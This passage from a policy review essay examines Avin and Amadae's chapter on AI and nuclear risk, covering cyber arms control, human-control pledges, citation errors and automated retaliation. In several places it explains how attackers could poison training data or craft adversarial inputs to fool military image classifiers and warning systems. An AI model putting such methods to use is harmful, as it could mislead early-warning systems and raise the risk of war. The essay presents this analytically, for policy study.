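
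However, military planners may also want to be able to disable those systems in a war. Lindsay describes Canopy Wing, a Cold War programme in which the United States combined electronic warfare and information operations to disrupt Soviet command. Warsaw Pact officials learned of it from spies, and said it "sent ice-cold shivers down our spines". Avin and Amadae's argument holds if a government values stability more than the chance to limit damage in a nuclear war. They assume that it does, but the wargame's teams readily used their exploits, which suggests that leaders may not have that preference in a crisis.

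Verification is another obstacle. Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer call a pledge not to attack command systems that serve nuclear forces "essentially impossible to verify". Lindsay argues that cyber arms control requires states to promise not to deceive in a field that depends on deception. Spying adds to the problem because, as Acton noted, a victim cannot easily tell it from preparation for an attack. A state might enter a rival's network only to check that its deterrent works, which could be stabilising if the rival never noticed. A norm that allowed spying would leave room for such misreadings, but forbidding it would mean intelligence agencies giving up one of their main sources.

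Stoutland and Pitts-Kiefer still favor a norm against attacking nuclear systems. They argue that if states had agreed to one, a victim would more readily suspect a non-state group and might avoid escalating against the wrong government. This would help in some crises, but it would also make it easier for a state that broke the agreement to escape suspicion. Schneider and colleagues suggest a remedy that doesn't depend on trust and that addresses confidence in the exploit, which did the most damage in the game. States can distribute their command networks and add more connections, so that no attacker can be confident of disabling them.

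### Treating opinion as a threat

Avin and Amadae count arms control advocates as part of the attack surface and give public opinion its own row in their table of measures. A government may monitor public opinion with machine learning, and the listed responses to an attack are to counter, attribute, expose and restrict. These are ordinary steps against a foreign agent, but Avin and Amadae propose no safeguard against their use on domestic critics.

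Avin and Amadae recommend milder measures in peacetime, including education, building trust, informing people about risks and working with the media. A government could also respond only by exposing secret foreign sponsorship, without acting against the opinion itself. That would keep most of the protection, but officials would need evidence of foreign direction before they acted, and a well-run campaign would be hard to trace.

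It is also unclear whether every such campaign does harm. In one version of the second scenario, country A tries to make country B less likely to answer an ambiguous threat with a nuclear attack. Avin and Amadae recommend something similar when they ask states to allow more time for decisions. The best reply is that A acts in secret. If B chooses to be more cautious, it can adjust its forces and tell its rivals that it can still retaliate. But if A has covertly made B more cautious, A may think that B won't respond and take risks that it would otherwise avoid. Whether the campaign is harmful then depends on how it changes B's behavior. Making B more patient with doubtful warnings could prevent an accidental war, but making B hesitate to retaliate after a confirmed attack could make war more likely.

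### Human control in 2026

Governments have so far made their clearest promises about the decision to launch. In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Saalman (2026), in *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, reports that China has since returned to vaguer language. In its November 2025 arms control white paper, China calls for human control of "relevant weapons systems" without naming nuclear ones.

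The American promise is somewhat wider. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review commits the United States to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision on nuclear use. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, repeated this commitment in testimony in March 2025 and said the command would use AI to speed up human decisions. The United States published no new posture review in 2025.

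All three countries that Saalman surveys appear to be bringing AI closer to their nuclear forces, although much of the evidence comes from technical, media and industry reports. In the United States, the uses include maintenance, planning and diagnostics for command equipment. In China, Saalman finds AI in radars, early-warning platforms and satellites. India says little about nuclear uses, but there are signs of AI in the production of nuclear-capable missiles and in warship management systems. In December 2024, the US Defense Department announced pilot projects for generative AI, with uses ranging from command and control to cyber defence. These were for the department at large, so they don't show what protects NC3.

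United Nations talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons leave a similar gap. They concern autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets. Rules on these weapons would not cover a program that sorts satellite pictures, because it does not attack anything. In May 2025, India told the other parties that human judgement over autonomous weapons is essential, but proposed excluding existing systems that keep a human in or on the loop. Neither China nor India has endorsed the separate 2024 *Blueprint for Action* on military AI, which calls for human control over nuclear use.

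A state could keep all these promises about launch and still run the risks that Avin and Amadae describe. If a satellite's image filter discards the wrong pictures, the analyst who writes the warning, the general who passes it on and the president who acts on it are all still human. The American wording about "informing" a decision comes closest to covering this case, but it requires only that a human be involved, not that anyone see the discarded pictures.

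## How have other writers on nuclear stability used the chapter?

Other writers mostly cite Avin and Amadae on how an attacker can fool or break into AI systems. Two of these citations are for an attack that the chapter never mentions. The chapter's broader idea, that a nuclear crisis can begin in systems far from the launch chain, is common in other work on the subject, but those writers usually reach it differently and often have different systems in mind.

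### The editor's summary and the data-poisoning mistake

The confusion starts in the closing chapter of the same volume, where Boulanin lists four limitations of current AI: it works only on narrow tasks, its behaviour is hard to explain or predict, it can absorb human bias, and attackers can exploit it. Boulanin cites Avin and Amadae on the last of these, writing that they "thoroughly demonstrated" that AI enlarges the attack surface of military systems and makes new attacks possible, "for instance spoofing involving data poisoning".

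"Demonstrated" is too strong a word for an essay that reasons from other people's experiments. The reference to data poisoning is wrong, although Boulanin had given Avin and Amadae comments on their work. Data poisoning means corrupting the examples from which a model learns. For example, an attacker might add mislabelled photographs to an image classifier's training set so that it learns to classify a certain kind of missile launcher as a lorry. Avin and Amadae write only about inputs crafted to fool a model that was trained on uncorrupted data.

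The two attacks call for different defences. A military can partly protect itself against poisoning by checking where its data come from, because a poisoner needs access to the data while engineers are still building the model. Those checks don't protect against a pattern painted on a vehicle's roof. Avin and Amadae come closest to describing poisoning when they suggest that country A might become a supplier of components for country B's military systems, but the example they cite is a news story about a tiny chip rather than training data.

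The mistake matters because it hides a gap in their proposals. A state that kept machine learning out of its nuclear systems would also keep out poisoned models, but Avin and Amadae would let states use machine learning to monitor personnel, infrastructure and public opinion. A program that learns about public opinion from social media learns from posts that anyone can write, including the foreign government it is supposed to catch. Avin and Amadae list no measure aimed at this problem.

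Boulanin makes no other use of Avin and Amadae's argument in the closing chapter. The sections on nuclear doctrine and on remedies draw on other contributors and leave out the satellites and simulators, the influence campaigns and the proposed ban on machine learning, so the conclusions make the essay look like a technical note on computer security. Boulanin endorses something close to one of their norms, an agreement not to interfere with command-and-control structures, but takes it from Anja Kaspersen and Chris King of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs.

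### Who else cites it, and for what

*AI and atoms* (He and Degtyarev, 2023), published four years later in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, contains the same error. The paper examines how AI could help a state produce the uranium and plutonium for nuclear weapons. Its review of earlier work cites Avin and Amadae for the use of AI to hack computer systems, poison training data and manipulate inputs.

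This list probably comes from somewhere else. In *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?*, a 2018 report for the RAND Corporation, Geist and Lohn reported that many experts feared enemies could corrupt a highly advanced system "by hacking, poisoning its training data, or manipulating its inputs". The same three items appear in the same order, and He and Degtyarev cite Geist and Lohn several times in an endnote to the sentence that contains the error. He and Degtyarev may have attached the wrong name to the list, or they may have followed Boulanin.

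In that endnote, He and Degtyarev also sort the literature into three camps. They place Avin and Amadae with Jean-Marc Rickli, another contributor to the SIPRI volume, among those who think AI will become able to undermine nuclear deterrence and so cause an arms race and instability. This is half right, since Avin and Amadae do expect deterrence to suffer, but they expect the harm to come from hacking and doubt, and they don't predict an arms race.

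Avin and Amadae's argument could have been useful to the article. He and Degtyarev describe learning programs that monitor centrifuges for signs of failure and could help operators run them more efficiently. They worry that such tools will help states build weapons in secret. They don't ask, as Avin and Amadae would, whether the same tools would give a saboteur a new way into an enrichment plant.

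SIPRI's own final report, *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020), takes up more of the chapter's subject. It cites Avin and Amadae with a "see also" in a passage on how a third party could use AI to fool warning systems or spread disinformation. The main source for that passage is a 2019 blog post by the analyst Mark Fitzpatrick, who imagined forged evidence that chemical or biological weapons had killed American soldiers in Syria. American doctrine might allow a nuclear response to such an attack. More forgeries could then show the United States putting its nuclear forces on high alert, and other states might do the same.

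Boulanin and colleagues doubt that such forgeries would lead to nuclear use, because nuclear-armed states should have the intelligence resources to expose them. The attacker would also need technical skill, data and an effective campaign to spread the material. Some Indian and Pakistani participants were less reassured, since only one state has to believe a forgery for a crisis to begin. Avin and Amadae also mention forged video, but as one part of a broader influence campaign. The objection about exposure is weaker there, because the campaign could also use true stories about nuclear accidents, which intelligence agencies could not disprove.

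Elsewhere, Boulanin and colleagues make an argument similar to Avin and Amadae's thesis without citing them. They warn that states afraid of falling behind may adopt AI too early, and that a simple error in a peripheral system could then have dramatic consequences. When they discuss the use of AI in cyberattacks on nuclear command systems, they cite an earlier chapter by Boulanin.

Other writers refer readers to the SIPRI series as a whole. For example, *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) suggests that a first strike could become more likely if a state gained better access to its adversary's intelligence or better protection for its own, then recommends all three SIPRI volumes for further discussion. Horowitz (2026) lists the 2020 report in a footnote on the literature. These references show that the project has readers, but not that Avin and Amadae's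 argument persuaded any of them.

None of these works sets out to refute the chapter. The closest to a criticism comes from Boulanin and colleagues, who complain that much of the writing on AI and nuclear weapons is abstract and centred on the West. They don't single out Avin and Amadae, but the chapter's scenario about "country A" and "country B" is abstract.

### Testing the argument against particular countries

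The workshops behind the 2020 report suggest the danger varies considerably by region. Participants discussed a modern version of an incident in September 1983, when Soviet computers showed five American missiles on the way. Stanislav Petrov, the officer in charge, reported a false alarm because he thought nobody would start a war with only five missiles. In the modern version, a warning system built with machine learning makes the mistake, and commanders have minutes to decide.

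A Russian expert replied that such false alarms "happen all the time", and that states with weapons on alert have learned to check one warning system against others. Boulanin and colleagues infer that a state using machine learning would probably combine several systems, each with its own algorithm and training data. This is a good answer to part of Avin and Amadae's case, because an input crafted to fool one model might fail against another, and a pattern designed for a camera would not fool a radar. Combining systems helps less if they all send their results through one network that an intruder controls.

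Other participants objected that some states lack the money or the will to build so many safeguards. They thought this kind of false alarm was unlikely in India or Pakistan outside a deep crisis, because neither country was reported to have early-warning systems or operationally deployed nuclear weapons at the time. Avin and Amadae's argument about detection therefore applies most directly to Russia and the United States, which can launch within minutes. Their argument about influencing officials and the public was probably more relevant to South Asia in 2020.

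### What others mean by the periphery

Like Avin and Amadae's chapter, Tamburrini's *Nuclear Weapons and the Militarization* (2023) discusses how AI-powered cyberattacks could lead to nuclear escalation. It also warns that deepfakes could erode the credibility and consistency of nuclear-armed states' leaders. This adds a mechanism to Avin and Amadae's account, because forged speeches could leave an adversary unsure which threats a president had really made. The overlap is not good evidence of influence, because cyberattacks and deepfakes were already familiar topics. Frank Sauer discusses malicious deepfakes in another chapter of the SIPRI volume.

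Tamburrini also discusses autonomous vessels that could trail submarines armed with nuclear missiles. Many writers see conventional machines like these as the main source of indirect risk. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, examine nuclear command and control, nuclear delivery vehicles and conventional autonomous systems. The first two are first-order matters in Avin and Amadae's terms, but the third is not. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green argue that militaries may feel they need to fight at machine speed, and that people may trust automated systems too readily. Both could turn a conventional conflict into an unintended nuclear one without any hacking.

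A scenario from the SIPRI workshops shows how this might happen. Underwater sensors near Murmansk, a major Russian naval base, pick up an unknown object that could be a submarine or an autonomous torpedo. Russia puts its naval and air forces on high alert. American surveillance detects the change, and the United States does the same. The object is actually a surveillance drone belonging to a non-nuclear American ally, which has lost control of it and has not told Washington.

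The scenario supports Avin and Amadae's claim that the outer systems deserve attention, since the drone has no connection to anyone's nuclear forces. But most of their proposed remedies would not help, because Russia's sensors work correctly, nobody has broken into a network, and a ban on machine learning in nuclear systems would not cover the drone. A prompt message from the ally would help more.

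Geist and Lohn raise a more direct difficulty. Their report came out of three workshops in 2017, where participants disagreed about whether AI could find and target all of a rival's mobile missile launchers. If it could, the rival would be unable to retaliate. One group, mostly nuclear-security experts, thought it was possible. A second group, which included a prominent machine learning specialist, replied that nearly all learning systems are vulnerable to adversarial manipulation, so the rival could fool the tracking system and hide its launchers.

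On this view, the vulnerability to adversarial examples that worries Avin and Amadae can also make nuclear war less likely. An adversarial example that fools a state's warning system is dangerous, but one that fools a system for tracking the other side's launchers protects that side's ability to retaliate, which deters a first strike. Avin and Amadae consider only the dangerous case. Geist and Lohn add that a tracking system can be destabilising if rivals merely believe it works, because a state that has hidden its launchers effectively could still fear that they had been found.

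### Reasons to keep watching the core

Avin and Amadae focused on the outer systems partly because militaries were reluctant to automate the core. Later work mostly supports this. Boulanin and colleagues found general agreement among nuclear experts that machine learning should be kept out of nuclear command and control. An exception came in 2019, when two American experts called for the United States to build a fully automated system.

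Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop Again*, explain why the agreement might not last. If a state fears that a first strike would destroy its command network, an automated system could assure it of retaliation and so strengthen deterrence. Very few scholars recommend this, but survival isn't the only reason a state might be tempted. Schwartz and Horowitz also ran survey experiments on automated nuclear threats. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), a study of how AI models behave in simulated nuclear crises, reads the survey results as suggesting that such threats may be more credible because they reduce human control. A leader who can no longer easily back down is harder to dismiss as bluffing. Survey answers don't show how a government would react in a real crisis, but they suggest that a reckless leader might hope to gain credibility through automation.

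This complicates the division between core and periphery, because problems in one can spread to the other. A government that doubts its communications has a reason to automate retaliation, as some teams did in the wargame by Schneider and colleagues. Once it does, weaknesses in its sensors and networks matter more.

The Soviet system Perimetr, or the Dead Hand, shows why. As Boulanin and colleagues describe it, the system had to be switched on first. It then checked whether a nuclear weapon had hit Soviet soil and whether it still had a link to the General Staff's war room. If there had been a strike and the link was dead, it passed launch authority to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker. An intruder would have met one of these conditions by cutting the link and another by supplying false data about an explosion. Without Perimetr, the same intrusion would have caused confusion but would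 not have transferred the power to launch.

Lin (2025) offers a different way to decide which systems need attention. Lin describes lower-risk uses of AI as those that have minimal stakes, already attract commercial developers, leave time for human review and have clear criteria for success. Operators can also isolate these systems if they fail, and have ways to limit the damage.

How well a system does on these tests doesn't depend on how far it is from the launch chain. A satellite's image filter is far from any missile and has many commercial counterparts, but it does badly on human review if nobody on the ground sees the pictures it discards. A planning simulator leaves time for review but has no clear measure of success, because nobody has fought the war it simulates. In both cases Lin's criteria support Avin and Amadae's concern about the periphery. But Lin also thinks AI could strengthen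 human control over nuclear weapons in appropriate contexts, and notes that controlling access to them remains a high security priority. A program that alerted guards to an intruder at a weapons store would be very close to the core. It might still pass most of Lin's tests if the guards could check each alarm and switch the program off, but a blanket ban on machine learning in nuclear systems could rule it out.
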